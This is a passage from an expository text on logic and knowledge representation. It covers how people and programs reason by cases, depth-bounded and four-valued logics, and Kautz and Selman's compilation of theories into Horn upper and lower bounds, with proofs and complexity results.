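Stanovich attributes the wrong answers to a lack of effort. He calls people "cognitive misers", who by default think in whatever way takes the least work. The puzzle does not give Anne's status, so they make the easiest inference, that they have too little information. According to Stanovich, most people can reason through the cases if told they need to, or if "cannot be determined" is not an option. In research with Maggie Toplak and Richard West, he found that people with high IQs were only slightly more likely to consider all the cases unprompted.

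University of Toronto Magazine similarly reports that most people can solve the puzzle if told to "consider all the possibilities". Neither article says how many people a prompt helps. Removing the third option is also a weak test, because someone guessing "yes" or "no" will be right half the time.

The academics are better evidence that people can have the ability to reason by cases and not use it. Proof by cases is a routine technique in mathematics, so the 47% who chose "cannot be determined" could presumably have considered both the case where Anne is married and the case where she isn't. They also had as much time as they wanted.

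But lack of effort doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Stanovich's other example of miserly thinking is a problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. All 34 of Cresswell and Speelman's first-year students of advanced mathematics got this right, but only 29% of them solved the puzzle about Anne. One difference may be that a quick sum shows that 10 cents is wrong, whereas a casual check doesn't rule out "cannot be determined", since Anne's marital status can't in fact be determined.

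When there are more cases, people's ability also becomes a limit. *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* describes a theory that people reason by imagining possibilities, but can consider only a few at a time because their working memory is limited. When they hear "if p then q", they first imagine only the possibility in which both are true. They can infer q from p using that possibility, but they have to imagine others to infer "not p" from "not q".

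If explicit knowledge is whatever an agent can derive on demand, someone who would solve the puzzle when prompted already knows the answer. She does not know it by Kaplan and Schubert's standard, which requires a belief to come without conscious effort.

### Explicit belief with four truth values

Levesque's 1984 logic of explicit belief replaces possible worlds with situations in which a statement may be true, false, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes what is true in every situation compatible with its beliefs. The agent need not believe "there is a dog or there is no dog", because a situation may not settle whether there is a dog.

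Allowing a statement to be both true and false has a more drastic effect, because an agent can then believe p and "if p then q" without believing q. In this logic, "if p then q" means "not p, or q". Suppose that in some situation p is both true and false, and q is neither. Then p is true, and "if p then q" is true because "not p" is true, but q is not true.

The advantage of such a weak logic is speed. If the beliefs and the query are both lists of clauses, the agent believes the query exactly when each of its clauses contains all the parts of some clause the agent already believes. A program can check this in polynomial time. But converting an arbitrary statement into clauses can make it exponentially longer. Levesque's definition is based on first-degree entailment (FDE), which is coNP-complete when statements can take any form, as D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas note in *Tractable depth-bounded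 approximations to FDE*.

Levesque's logic allows some reasoning by cases. Suppose an agent believes "either Anne is married and Jack is happy, or Anne is unmarried and Jack is happy". In every situation that fits this belief, one of the two alternatives is true, and Jack is happy in both, so the agent also believes that Jack is happy. Forward chaining cannot split cases, but it can apply rules, which Levesque's logic cannot. Levesque's puzzle requires both, so neither method solves it.

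### Levels of belief

Levesque, Gerhard Lakemeyer and others later developed a logic that allows both unit resolution and case splits, and limits only the splits. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018) analyse its complexity in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*. At level 0, an agent believes the clauses in its knowledge base, whatever unit resolution derives from them, and any clause that contains all the literals of one it already believes. It believes a statement at level k + 1 if there is a term for which each possible value, when added to the knowledge base, would make the agent believe the statement at level k.

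In the puzzle the agent believes c at level 1, because it can split on whether Anne is married. An agent can also split on a term with more than two possible values. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the agent knows that Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and that her father is rich. It splits on who her father is. If he is Frank, then Frank is rich, if he is Fred, then Fred is rich, and anyone else would contradict what the agent knows. So at level 1 it believes that Frank or Fred is rich.

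Beliefs at one level carry over to the next, and the logic never leads from true statements to false ones. Given enough levels, the agent believes everything that follows from its knowledge base. It needs at most as many levels as there are different terms in the knowledge base and the query.

At any fixed level, a program can decide in polynomial time whether an agent believes a statement. If m is the combined length of the knowledge base and the query, a known procedure takes time proportional to at most 2ᵏ · mᵏ⁺³. For m = 1,000, a computer that performs a billion steps per second, with a constant factor of 1, would take at most:

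| Level | Time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 second |
| 1 | 33 minutes |
| 2 | 46 days |
| 3 | 250 years |

These are upper limits, and many queries take far less time, but the exponent rises with each level. Supporters of the approach expect low levels to be enough for most everyday problems. Chen and colleagues say experiments confirm this for Sudoku and Minesweeper, which are much more confined than everyday problems.

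### Why a limit can make reasoning harder

Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the level is part of the input instead of fixed in advance. This is surprising, because deciding whether a statement follows with no limit on splits is only coNP-complete. The difference arises because a reasoner with a limited number of splits has to use them well.

Suppose that Zoe has four rules:

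- If the gate is open and the dog is loose, the hen is at risk.
- If the gate is open and the dog is tied up, the hen is at risk.
- If the gate is shut and the fence has a hole, the hen is at risk.
- If the gate is shut and the fence has no hole, the hen is at risk.

The hen is at risk whatever the facts are. Suppose Zoe may split only on the gate, the dog and the fence, and at most twice along any line of reasoning. If she starts with the gate, two splits are enough, because she can then split on the dog if the gate is open and on the fence if it is shut. If she starts with the dog, she still needs to consider both the gate and the fence, so two splits are not enough. A reasoner with no limit could split on all three in any order.

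Searching for the best splits is like a game in which Zoe picks a term, an opponent picks its value, and Zoe picks the next term. Questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, there is a choice...?" are typical of PSPACE. Chen and colleagues prove PSPACE-hardness by translating such questions into knowledge bases, adding clauses that force the reasoner to split in a particular order. The result holds even for propositional logic.

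A fixed-parameter algorithm would keep the level k out of the exponent of the running time. In the propositional case, however, the problem with k as the parameter is complete for the class W[P], so it has such an algorithm only if every problem in W[P] has one, which nobody has shown. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameters are the number of terms and the number of their possible values, but that helps only with small vocabularies.

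With a limit on splits, it thus takes little computation to find out what an agent believes at level 1, say, but finding the lowest level at which the agent believes something can take a great deal. An analyst has to solve this harder problem to learn how many splits an adversary would need to work out a secret.

### Actual and virtual information

D'Agostino (2015), in *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, starts from the meaning of words such as "or" and "not". A statement is true for an agent if the agent has the information that it is true, false if the agent has the information that it is false, and indeterminate otherwise. D'Agostino calls information "actual" if the agent has it and "virtual" if the agent only supposes it for the sake of argument, as in reasoning by cases.

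An ordinary truth table is inadequate for three values, as the philosopher W.V.O. Quine had noticed. Suppose someone has glimpsed an animal and neither affirms nor denies that it is a mouse, that it is a chipmunk, or that it is in the kitchen. She will deny that it is both a mouse and a chipmunk, but she may have no view on whether it is a mouse and in the kitchen. The components are indeterminate in both examples, but only the first compound is false. D'Agostino's tables therefore allow "p and q" to be either false or indeterminate when p and q are both indeterminate, and "p or q" to be either true or indeterminate.

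A statement follows at depth 0 if it is true under every assignment of the three values that satisfies the tables and makes the premises true. In Levesque's puzzle, one such assignment makes the three clauses true while a, b and c are all indeterminate, so c does not follow at depth 0.

The agent can still infer a good deal at depth 0. If it learns that Anne is not married, it can infer b from "a or b", then c. It can also make an inference that McAllester's eleven linear-time rules leave out. From "the gate is open" and "the gate is not both open and shut", it can infer that the gate is not shut.

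Greater depths add a single rule, which Baldi (2020) describes as reflecting the principle of bivalence, that every statement is either true or false. The agent may suppose that a statement is true, then that it is false, and keep whatever follows in both cases. The depth is the maximum number of nested uses of this rule, and Levesque's puzzle needs depth 1. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay, in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, show that the system at each depth is tractable and that the systems approach classical logic as the depth increases.

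This is close to levels of belief, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether their PSPACE result carries over. D'Agostino adds an explanation of why reasoning by cases is a natural boundary: before that point, the agent uses only information it has. *Tractable Depth-Bounded Approximations to FDE* makes the stronger claim that inferences requiring more virtual information are harder for both computers and people. It also applies depth limits to FDE.

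The approach is still developing. D'Agostino, Gabbay and colleagues published the book *Depth-Bounded Reasoning* in 2024. In later work, Solares Rojas adds a requirement to the table for "if" and restricts suppositions to a limited set of formulas. *Bounded Reasoning and Depth-Bounded Boolean Logics* combines depth limits with logic programming, so an agent can also withdraw conclusions.

### A depth limit or a Horn restriction

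A Horn restriction limits what an agent can know, whereas a depth limit only restricts how it can use what it knows. A depth limit is more realistic in this respect, because people often know that one of two things is true without knowing which, as Zoe did when she heard rustling. They also use such knowledge without supposing anything, for example when they rule out one alternative and conclude the other.

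Depth is less successful at predicting which inferences people find easy. Given "if p then q", inferring q from p and inferring "not p" from "not q" are both possible at depth 0 and at belief level 0, but around 100% of people make the first inference and only 60% make the second. Forward chaining fits these results better because it makes only the first inference. Ragni and colleagues describe a family of psychological theories on which the mind has a rule for the first inference but not for the second. To get "not p", a person has to suppose p, derive q and notice the contradiction. A model that combines forward chaining with a limited number of suppositions would therefore fit the evidence better than a depth limit or a Horn restriction alone. It still would not explain the invalid inferences that most people make.

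Even in that model, a person would not have a fixed depth. Most people answer Levesque's puzzle as if they could make no suppositions, but if Stanovich is right, a hint is enough to get them to make one. People may also make a supposition more easily when the premises suggest it, as "not q" suggests supposing p. The experiments on the puzzle and on "if" did not vary the number of nested suppositions, so they do not test whether difficulty rises with depth.

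Depth doesn't measure everything that makes reasoning hard. The puzzle with thirty people between Jack and George needs only one supposition, and so would a version with a million people, though nobody could follow a chain that long unaided. In Lakemeyer and Levesque's levels, splitting on someone's birthday counts as one split, even though it produces 366 cases.

A depth limit also makes an agent's beliefs hard to predict, a problem that Konolige assumed closure to avoid. Suppose an agent that can make only one split faces two separate puzzles like the one about Anne, and knows that it wins a prize if the answer to both is yes. It believes that each answer is yes, since one split shows it, but it does not believe that it wins the prize, because that takes two splits, one inside the other. If it stores the first answer as a new fact, a single split is enough. An observer therefore cannot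 predict what the agent believes without knowing which answers it has stored, even when it already believed those answers. A Horn reasoner that derives everything its rules allow does not have this problem, and it runs in linear time. A program can provide some of the benefit of both approaches by working through the cases in advance and storing its conclusions as Horn rules.

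## Approximating a knowledge base from above and below by Horn theories

Working through cases in advance is a form of knowledge compilation, which means translating a knowledge base ahead of time into a form that makes queries quick to answer. This is worthwhile when the knowledge rarely changes but is queried often. Marquis's survey (2015) describes a program that helps customers choose a car. The rules about which engines, seats and colours go together stay fixed, but after every choice the program has to check whether the company can build a car that fits all the choices so far.

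Bart Selman and Henry Kautz introduced a way of compiling knowledge into Horn theories in *Knowledge Compilation Using Horn Approximations* (1991) and described it more fully in *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation* (1996). They wanted an alternative to the two usual ways of getting fast answers, which were to restrict the language and to weaken the inference. Many applications need to state things that a restricted language, such as Horn clauses, cannot express. Weakening the inference by stopping after a fixed number of steps makes a system fast, but it is hard to say in general what such a system can infer, and a query that runs out of time gets no answer. Levesque's four-valued logic, another way to weaken inference, is clearly defined but doesn't allow the inference from p and "if p then q" to q.

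In Selman and Kautz's method, users write clauses of any kind and the system translates them into Horn clauses. An exact translation is often impossible. For example, no Horn theory is equivalent to "p or q". The system therefore stores two Horn theories, one weaker than the original and one stronger.

### Upper and lower bounds

Let M(T) be the set of models of a theory T. A Horn theory U is a Horn upper bound of T if every model of T is a model of U. A Horn theory L is a Horn lower bound of T if every model of L is a model of T. In symbols:

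M(L) ⊆ M(T) ⊆ M(U)

"Upper" and "lower" refer to the sets of models, not to logical strength. A theory with more models rules out less, so an upper bound is logically weaker than T and follows from it, while a lower bound is stronger and entails T.

The least Horn upper bound (LUB) is the strongest Horn theory that T entails. A greatest Horn lower bound (GLB) is a weakest Horn theory that entails T, so no other Horn lower bound has all of its models and more.

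Kautz and Selman's first example has three clauses:

- if a then c
- if b then c
- a or b

If c is false, the first two clauses require a and b to be false, and the third clause then fails. So c is true in every model. The table lists the four assignments in which c is true.

| a | b | c | Model of the theory? | Model of "c"? | Model of "a and c"? | Model of "b and c"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
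| true | true | true | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| true | false | true | yes | yes | yes | no |
| false | true | true | yes | yes | no | yes |
| false | false | true | no | yes | no | no |

An upper bound must include the second and third rows. Because the models of a Horn theory are closed under intersection, it must also include their intersection, the fourth row, in which only c is true. The four rows are closed under intersection and are exactly the models of the fact c, so c is the LUB.

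The same construction works for any theory if we take its models and add intersections until there are no new ones. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) use this argument in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* to show that every theory has exactly one LUB up to logical equivalence, which they call the Horn envelope.

A lower bound cannot include both the second and third rows, because it would then include the fourth, which is not a model of the theory. Leaving out the third row gives "a and c", and leaving out the second gives "b and c". Neither set of models contains the other, so both theories are GLBs.

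A theory has only one LUB, up to logical equivalence, because joining two different LUBs with "and" would give a stronger Horn upper bound, so neither would have been the least. This argument doesn't rule out several GLBs, because joining two GLBs with "or" gives a theory that still entails the original but may not be equivalent to any Horn theory.

The three clauses are those of Levesque's puzzle about Anne, where a means "Anne is married" and b means "Anne is unmarried". Forward chaining alone could not solve the puzzle, but an agent that has compiled the clauses stores the answer, c, as a fact and can give it immediately without supposing anything. The two GLBs correspond to the cases in which Anne is married and in which she is unmarried.

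### Answering with two bounds

The system answers a query as follows:

1. If the upper bound entails the query, answer "yes".
2. Otherwise, if the lower bound does not entail the query, answer "no".
3. Otherwise, answer "don't know", or run a general inference procedure on the original theory.

The first two steps never give a wrong answer. The theory entails the upper bound, and therefore everything the upper bound entails. The lower bound entails the theory, so the theory cannot entail a query that the lower bound does not. Kautz and Selman note in their patent on the method, *Optimization of information bases*, that the "yes" and "no" answers are correct even if the bounds are not the best possible. Both steps take linear time if the query is a clause or several clauses joined by "and".

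The procedure's answers "no" and "don't know" correspond to "No" and "?" in Halpern, Moses and Vardi's model of algorithmic knowledge, so "no" does not mean that the query is false. In their terms, the procedure is a sound algorithm for what the agent implicitly knows.

| Query | Does the theory entail it? | Does the LUB entail it? | Answer if the GLB is "a and c" | Answer if the GLB is "b and c" |
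|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a | no | no | don't know | no |
| b | no | no | no | don't know |
| a or b | yes | no | don't know | don't know |

The answer to the query a depends on which GLB the system stores. If it stores "b and c", which does not entail a, the system correctly answers "no". If it stores "a and c", which does entail a, the system cannot determine whether a follows from the theory or only from what the bound adds.

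The answer to the query "a or b" is "don't know" with either GLB, even though "a or b" is one of the theory's own clauses. The LUB is too weak to entail it, and no lower bound can show that it doesn't follow from the theory, because every lower bound entails everything the theory entails.

Kautz and Selman present the method as sacrificing neither expressive power nor completeness, but it is complete only if the system falls back on general inference in step 3, and those queries may take as long as they would have without compilation. A system that instead answers "don't know" is always fast once it has the bounds, but it is incomplete. That may be acceptable if the system can find the answer another way, as when a robot uses its sensors to check a fact that would take too long to infer.

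### Strengthening clauses to find a lower bound

A Horn strengthening of a clause keeps one of its unnegated atoms and deletes the others. The clause "if r, then p or q" has two strengthenings, "if r then p" and "if r then q". The only strengthening of a Horn clause is the clause itself. A strengthening of a theory replaces each clause with one of its strengthenings.

Every strengthening of a theory is a Horn lower bound, because deleting literals from a clause makes it stronger. Every GLB is also equivalent to some strengthening of the theory. The proof uses the fact that a Horn theory entails a clause only if it also entails one of the clause's strengthenings.

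Suppose a Horn theory entails "if r, then p or q". Adding r as a fact gives a larger Horn theory that entails "p or q". A consistent Horn theory that entails a disjunction of atoms must entail one of the atoms, so if the larger theory is consistent, it entails p or it entails q, and the original theory therefore entails "if r then p" or "if r then q". If the larger theory is inconsistent, the original entails "not r", and therefore entails both "if r then p" and "if r then q".

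Since a GLB entails every clause of the theory, it also entails a strengthening of each. Together, these strengthenings form a Horn lower bound at least as weak as the GLB. No Horn lower bound is weaker than a GLB, so this one is equivalent to it.

The algorithm can therefore find a GLB by going through the strengthenings one at a time. It stores the first one, then replaces the stored theory with the next strengthening whenever the stored theory entails it, because the next one is then at least as weak. Kautz and Selman illustrate this with the clauses "if a, then b or c" and "a or b", which together have four strengthenings.

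| Strengthening | Equivalent to | Stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| if a then b; a | a and b | a and b |
| if a then b; b | b | b |
| if a then c; a | a and c | b |
| if a then c; b | b, and if a then c | b |

The algorithm returns b. The third strengthening, "a and c", is another GLB, which the algorithm would have found if it had started there. The fourth is a lower bound but not a GLB, because it is stronger than b.

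The result is never longer than the original theory, and if someone interrupts the algorithm, whatever it has stored is still a valid lower bound. Running it to the end can take a very long time, because thirty clauses of the form "p or q" have more than a billion combined strengthenings. Adding Horn clauses does not increase that number.

Cadoli and Scarcello (2000) prove in *Semantical and computational aspects of Horn approximations* that finding a GLB is NP-equivalent, meaning that it is NP-hard but a program with instant answers to questions in NP could do it in polynomial time. Finding one GLB is therefore not fundamentally harder than deciding satisfiability, even though there are many strengthenings.

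### Resolving clauses to find the upper bound

Resolution takes one clause containing an atom p and another containing "not p", and forms a new clause from all their other literals. The new clause is true whenever both of the old ones are, because if p is false, another literal in the first clause must be true, and if p is true, another literal in the second must be.

To find the LUB, the algorithm repeatedly resolves two clauses, at least one of which is not Horn. It discards the result if it contains all the literals of an existing clause, since it then adds nothing. Otherwise the algorithm keeps the result and deletes any older clauses that the result makes redundant. When it can find nothing new, it returns the Horn clauses. It takes two steps on the clauses from the puzzle.

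| Step | Clauses resolved | New clause | Horn clauses afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | if a then c; if b then c |
| 1 | "a or b" and "not a, or c" | b or c | if a then c; if b then c |
| 2 | "b or c" and "not b, or c" | c | c |

At any point, the Horn clauses form an upper bound. If someone asks about c after the first step, the system answers "don't know", because the two rules do not entail c but either GLB does. After the second step, it answers "yes". Kautz and Selman's patent describes a system that compiles in the background when no more urgent tasks are running and answers queries from the best bounds it has so far.

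The algorithm never resolves two Horn clauses with each other. A theory that consists only of Horn clauses is its own LUB, and resolving those clauses can produce exponentially many more without improving the bound. Forward chaining can draw those conclusions later, when they are needed to answer a query.

In another of Kautz and Selman's examples, the clauses are "if a then b", "if b then c" and "a or b". The algorithm resolves the first with the third to get b, then stops. It returns b and "if b then c" but not c, which forward chaining can derive from them in one step. The algorithm can safely leave such steps to forward chaining because one can rearrange any resolution proof of a Horn clause so that all the steps between two Horn clauses come last. Del Val (1995) proved the algorithm correct in *An Analysis of Approximate Knowledge Compilation*.

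### Which queries the upper bound can answer

An implicate of a theory is a clause that the theory entails. An implicate is prime if the theory entails no clause made up of only some of the implicate's literals. The prime implicates in the puzzle are c and "a or b". The clause "b or c" is also an implicate, but it is not prime because the theory entails c alone.

The LUB is logically equivalent to the set of the theory's Horn prime implicates. The theory entails each of them, so they form a Horn upper bound. Any Horn clause that the theory entails contains a prime implicate, which must also be Horn because deleting literals from a clause cannot add an unnegated atom. The Horn prime implicates therefore entail every Horn clause that the theory entails, so no Horn upper bound can be stronger.

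The LUB therefore entails a Horn clause if and only if the original theory does, so it is complete for Horn queries. Horn clauses include every atom, every negated atom and every rule with a single conclusion.

This means the system can avoid the difficulty with query *a*. The query is a Horn clause that the LUB does not entail, so the theory does not entail it either, and the system could answer "no" without looking at a GLB. The three-step procedure does not use this shortcut, and the shortcut would be unsafe if the algorithm were still working on the upper bound. Once the system has the true LUB, it needs a lower bound only for queries that are not Horn.

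Schachte, Søndergaard and colleagues (2010), in *Information loss in knowledge compilation*, further reduce the need for lower bounds by adding a second upper bound. This bound uses clauses with at most one negated atom, sometimes called reverse-Horn clauses, which are as easy to reason with as Horn clauses. Any clause with up to three atoms, negated or not, has at most one unnegated atom or at most one negated atom, so the two LUBs can settle any query made of such clauses. For example, every clause in the puzzle is reverse-Horn, so the reverse-Horn LUB is the theory itself and gives the answer "yes" to "a or b". The two bounds may be unable to settle a longer clause, such as "if p and q, then r or s".

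### Compiling into other languages

Del Val characterised LUBs independently of the target language and showed that the resolution algorithm works for any class of clauses closed under subsumption, meaning that deleting literals from a clause in the class always leaves a clause in the class. The condition holds for clauses with at most two literals. It also holds for clauses that avoid a given list of atoms, a restriction that is useful if no query will mention those atoms. It fails for clauses with exactly one unnegated atom, since deleting q from "not p, or q" leaves "not p", which has none.

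Kautz and Selman also apply the idea to definitions of concepts. Suppose a fast classifier can handle "all friends" but not "all male friends". It cannot represent the concept "person whose male friends are all doctors with a specialty", but it can store a more general concept, "person", and a more specific one, "person whose friends are all doctors with a specialty".

Approximation is harder in first-order logic, where rules can contain variables. GLBs still exist, because a set of clauses has finitely many strengthenings, but some finite theories have no finite Horn LUB. Taking only the Horn clauses that resolution produces is also not enough to find the LUB. Kautz and Selman give an example that can be read as "everyone trusts Bob, or Alice trusts everyone". This is not a Horn clause, but in either case Alice trusts Bob, which is a Horn clause that the LUB must entail. *Approximate knowledge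 compilation* (1996) extends both the resolution algorithm and a newer algorithm, which can take exponentially less computation, to first-order theories.

### Why compilation cannot always be fast

A theory is consistent if and only if its LUB is consistent, and the same is true of its GLBs. If the theory has a model, that model is also a model of every upper bound, including the LUB. The atoms the model makes true, together with the negations of those it makes false, form a Horn theory with exactly one model. This Horn theory is a greater lower bound than any inconsistent theory, so an inconsistent theory cannot be a GLB. If the original theory has no models, an inconsistent Horn theory such as "p and not p" is both its LUB and its GLB.

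No program can find either bound in polynomial time unless P = NP. A program that could would also be able to check in linear time whether the bound was consistent, and so decide whether the original theory was, which is an NP-complete problem for arbitrary clauses. Allowing long bounds doesn't help, since writing down a bound of exponential length takes exponential time.

The difficulty of computing the bounds is a reason to compile them in advance. Kautz and Selman observe that if the bounds were quick to compute, they could not be very good, because they would sometimes fail to detect an inconsistency. The hope is that, with enough queries, compiling once will be worth the time it takes. Whether it is depends partly on how long the LUB is, since it can be far longer than the original theory.

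### What a lower bound assumes

A model of a theory is minimal if no other model's true atoms are a proper subset of its own. The puzzle has two minimal models, one in which only a and c are true and one in which only b and c are true. These are also the least models of its two GLBs. Cadoli and Scarcello prove that the minimal models of any theory are exactly the least models of its GLBs.

To see why, take a minimal model of the theory. The Horn theory with only that model is a lower bound, so some GLB includes the model. The least model of that GLB is also a model of the theory and makes no additional atoms true, so by minimality the two models are the same. Conversely, suppose that the least model of some GLB were not minimal. Then the theory would have a smaller model, whose intersection with any model of the GLB would be the smaller model. Adding it to the GLB's models would keep them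 closed under intersection, so the GLB would not be a greatest lower bound.

Choosing a GLB thus means deciding how to make the theory's disjunctions true without making more atoms true than necessary. In the puzzle, the choice is whether Anne is married or unmarried.

Kautz and Selman prove that a theory is logically equivalent to the disjunction of all its GLBs, because every model of the theory is a model of at least one GLB. The theory therefore entails a query if and only if every GLB does. Checking every GLB amounts to reasoning by cases, with one GLB per case, and has the same drawback, since there can be exponentially many cases.

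A system that stores only one GLB may choose badly. In an example that Schachte and colleagues repeat from Zanuttini, stated here with 33 atoms, exactly one of p, q and r is true. If p is true, the other thirty atoms can take any values, but if p is false, all thirty are false. One GLB makes p true and has more than a billion models, while another makes q true and has only one.

The theory does not entail the negation of any of the thirty atoms. The GLB with p is enough to show this, but the GLB with q is not, because it entails that all thirty are false. Choosing the GLB with the most models would help, but Gogic, Papadimitriou and Sideri report in *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge* that finding it is NP-hard, as is even coming within some constant factor of the maximum.

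Using a stronger theory to reject conclusions is older than knowledge compilation. Kautz and Selman compare GLBs to the diagrams in Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1959. The program did not try to prove statements that were false in the diagram. A diagram is a single model, so it can contain accidental truths, such as two sides being equal. A GLB usually has many models, so it has fewer accidental truths.

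A lower bound can be useful without being a greatest one. *Reduced Ordered Binary Decision Diagram with Implied Literals* (2011) describes a program that finds all the atoms and negated atoms that a theory entails. It starts from one model and builds a Horn lower bound around it, which in one example has six models. The larger bound rules out more candidates, so the program calls a SAT solver twice, instead of the three to five times the more general method needs.

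### What the agent knows

Suppose that a theory's models are exactly the situations an agent cannot rule out, so that the agent implicitly knows whatever the theory entails. If we define its explicit knowledge as what the LUB entails, then the agent implicitly knows everything it explicitly knows. The converse holds for Horn clauses but not in general.

How much an agent loses by compiling depends on whether its alternatives lead to a common conclusion. In the puzzle, both alternatives lead to c. Zoe's theory outside the hen yard was "h or d" (there is a hen or a dog) and "not d, or g" (there is no dog, or the gate is open). Its LUB is only the second clause, so compiling discards everything she learned from the rustling. She implicitly knows "h or g" but cannot derive it from the LUB.

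A GLB cannot describe what the agent knows. An agent that treated "a and c" as knowledge would believe that Anne is married, which nothing in the puzzle supports. The extra assumption does no harm in the query procedure, because the procedure uses the GLB only to reject queries, and a query that does not follow with the assumption cannot follow without it. The agent can therefore use a GLB only to find out what it does not know. This is still useful, since an agent that merely applies rules may have no way to establish that something does not follow from its information.

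An agent with a LUB is easier to predict than one with a depth limit. An agent limited to one split could solve two separate puzzles like Anne's but could not conclude that it had won the prize for solving both. "It wins the prize" is an atom, so the LUB entails it if the theory does, however many cases the proof requires. An agent with a LUB knows everything the LUB entails, so its knowledge is also closed under logical consequence. This doesn't make the agent omniscient with respect to its original information, and it can still answer queries in clause form in time proportional to their length and that of the LUB.

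Suppose the agent observes p after it has compiled its theory. The theory together with p entails a Horn clause C exactly when the theory alone entails "not p, or C". That clause is also Horn, so the LUB entails it too. The agent can therefore add p to the LUB as a fact without missing any Horn conclusions. This suits the deductive model, in which all observations are facts like p.

Negative information is different. If Zoe learns that there is no dog, her original theory lets her conclude that there is a hen, but her LUB does not, because it no longer contains "h or d". She has to go back to the original clauses to draw that conclusion.

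New information may also contradict what the agent has compiled. Gogic and colleagues propose revising each bound separately, then replacing the revised upper bound with its LUB and the revised lower bound with one of its GLBs. Suppose an agent believes that the gate is open and the dog is loose, then learns that these are not both true. On some standard accounts of belief revision, it should now believe that exactly one of them is true. The new upper bound implies only that they are not both true, while the new lower bound implies that a particular one is true and the other false. If the new information is a single Horn clause, the revision takes linear time. After such revisions, however, the two Horn theories may no longer be bounds on any one theory, so "yes" and "no" answers lose the guarantee they had when the agent first compiled its knowledge.

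## What Horn approximation costs and how much knowledge it loses

An agent can query the least Horn upper bound (LUB) of a theory in time proportional to the bound's length, and Horn queries get the same answers from the LUB as from the theory. But the LUB can be far longer than the theory, and it leaves out whatever Horn clauses cannot express.

### A short theory with a long upper bound

Kautz and Selman illustrate the problem of length with a theory about who is a cognitive scientist:

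1. Anyone who is a computer scientist, a philosopher and a psychologist is a cognitive scientist.
2. Anyone who reads McCarthy is a computer scientist or a cognitive scientist.
3. Anyone who reads Dennett is a philosopher or a cognitive scientist.
4. Anyone who reads Kosslyn is a psychologist or a cognitive scientist.

Only clause 1 is Horn. Suppose Ruth is a computer scientist who reads Dennett and Kosslyn. If she were not a cognitive scientist, she would have to be a philosopher and a psychologist by clauses 3 and 4. By clause 1 she would then be a cognitive scientist, which is a contradiction, so she must be one. Forward chaining cannot reach this conclusion because it cannot use clauses 3 and 4.

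The LUB needs a rule that covers Ruth. Resolving clause 1 with clause 2 replaces the premise "is a computer scientist" with "reads McCarthy", and clauses 3 and 4 allow similar replacements. The resulting rules each take one premise from every row of this table and conclude that the person is a cognitive scientist.

| Field | Original premise | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | is a computer scientist | reads McCarthy |
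| Philosophy | is a philosopher | reads Dennett |
| Psychology | is a psychologist | reads Kosslyn |

There are 2³ = 8 such rules, and no smaller set of clauses over the same atoms is equivalent to them. All eight have the same conclusion, which is never a premise, so no two of them resolve. Any non-tautological clause they entail must therefore contain all the literals (atoms and negated atoms) of at least one rule. If seven clauses were equivalent to the eight rules, each would contain all the literals of some rule, so seven of the rules would entail all seven clauses and therefore the eighth rule. The eighth rule would then have to contain all the literals of another rule, which is impossible because the rules are all different and equally long.

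Each additional field adds one clause to the theory and doubles the number of rules in the LUB. With thirty fields, the theory has 31 clauses, while the LUB has more than a billion rules and about 33 billion literals. Answering a query in time proportional to the LUB's length may be no faster than reasoning from the original theory.

### Learning a concept to save space

The LUB is this long only in the original vocabulary. Kautz and Selman add the concept of a "computer science buff", who is either a computer scientist or a reader of McCarthy, and define philosophy buffs and psychology buffs in the same way. Seven rules are then enough for the LUB. Six classify the members of each profession and the readers of each author as buffs in the corresponding field, and the seventh classifies anyone who is a buff in all three fields as a cognitive scientist. Forward chaining can now derive that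 Ruth is a buff in all three fields and therefore a cognitive scientist.

The new concepts reduce the LUB from 32 literals to 16 with three fields, and from about 33 billion to 151 with thirty.

Kautz and Selman describe this as teaching the system new concepts, and in other work they propose a way for the system to find useful ones itself. The enlarged theory entails the same statements in the old vocabulary as before, so the definitions don't change the agent's implicit knowledge of anyone's profession or reading. They do let the agent store that knowledge in a usable form.

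An agent without the concept of a buff understands every question about cognitive scientists and only lacks a compact way to answer them, unlike William III, who could not have understood a question about nuclear war because he had no concept of it. The need for compact answers may be one reason why experts invent technical terms, although the example was constructed to make the terms useful and does not show how hard it is to find good ones.

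### When no representation is short enough

New concepts probably cannot shorten every LUB. Kautz and Selman prove that, unless the class non-uniform P contains NP, no kind of data structure can represent every LUB and let an agent answer Horn queries in time polynomial in the lengths of the original theory and the query. This holds however long the data structure takes to build, and whether or not it consists of clauses.

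A problem is in non-uniform P if, for each input length n, some circuit of size polynomial in n gives the right answer for all inputs of that length. The circuits for different lengths can be unrelated, and there may be no way to find them. The class therefore contains problems that no program can solve. For example, suppose the answer for every input of length n is "yes" if program number n halts on all inputs, and "no" otherwise. For each n, the correct circuit is either one that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no", but no general procedure can determine which.

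A compiled knowledge base resembles such a circuit, because only the time it takes to answer counts, however much work went into preparing it. The proof uses this by constructing, for each n, a single theory that contains every three-literal clause over n atoms, each with its own switch. The clause "p or q or r" becomes "if s, then p or q or r", where s is a new atom that acts as the switch. For 200 atoms, the theory has about 10.5 million clauses.

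A selection of the three-literal clauses is unsatisfiable exactly when the theory entails that their switches are not all on. This is because the switches can all be on only if the selected clauses have a model, and any such model can be extended to a model of the theory by turning those switches on and the others off. The query contains only negated atoms, which makes it Horn, so the LUB gives the same answer as the theory. A fast data structure for this one LUB would therefore settle every such satisfiability question over n atoms. If one existed for every n, non-uniform P would contain NP.

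Conversely, if non-uniform P contains NP, polynomial-size circuits for satisfiability can answer Horn queries to any LUB. Whether LUBs always have an efficient representation is therefore equivalent to whether non-uniform P contains NP, a major open question in complexity theory. Most theorists expect the answer to be no, because Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1982 that a yes would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes built on NP that appear to get harder at each level, to its second level.

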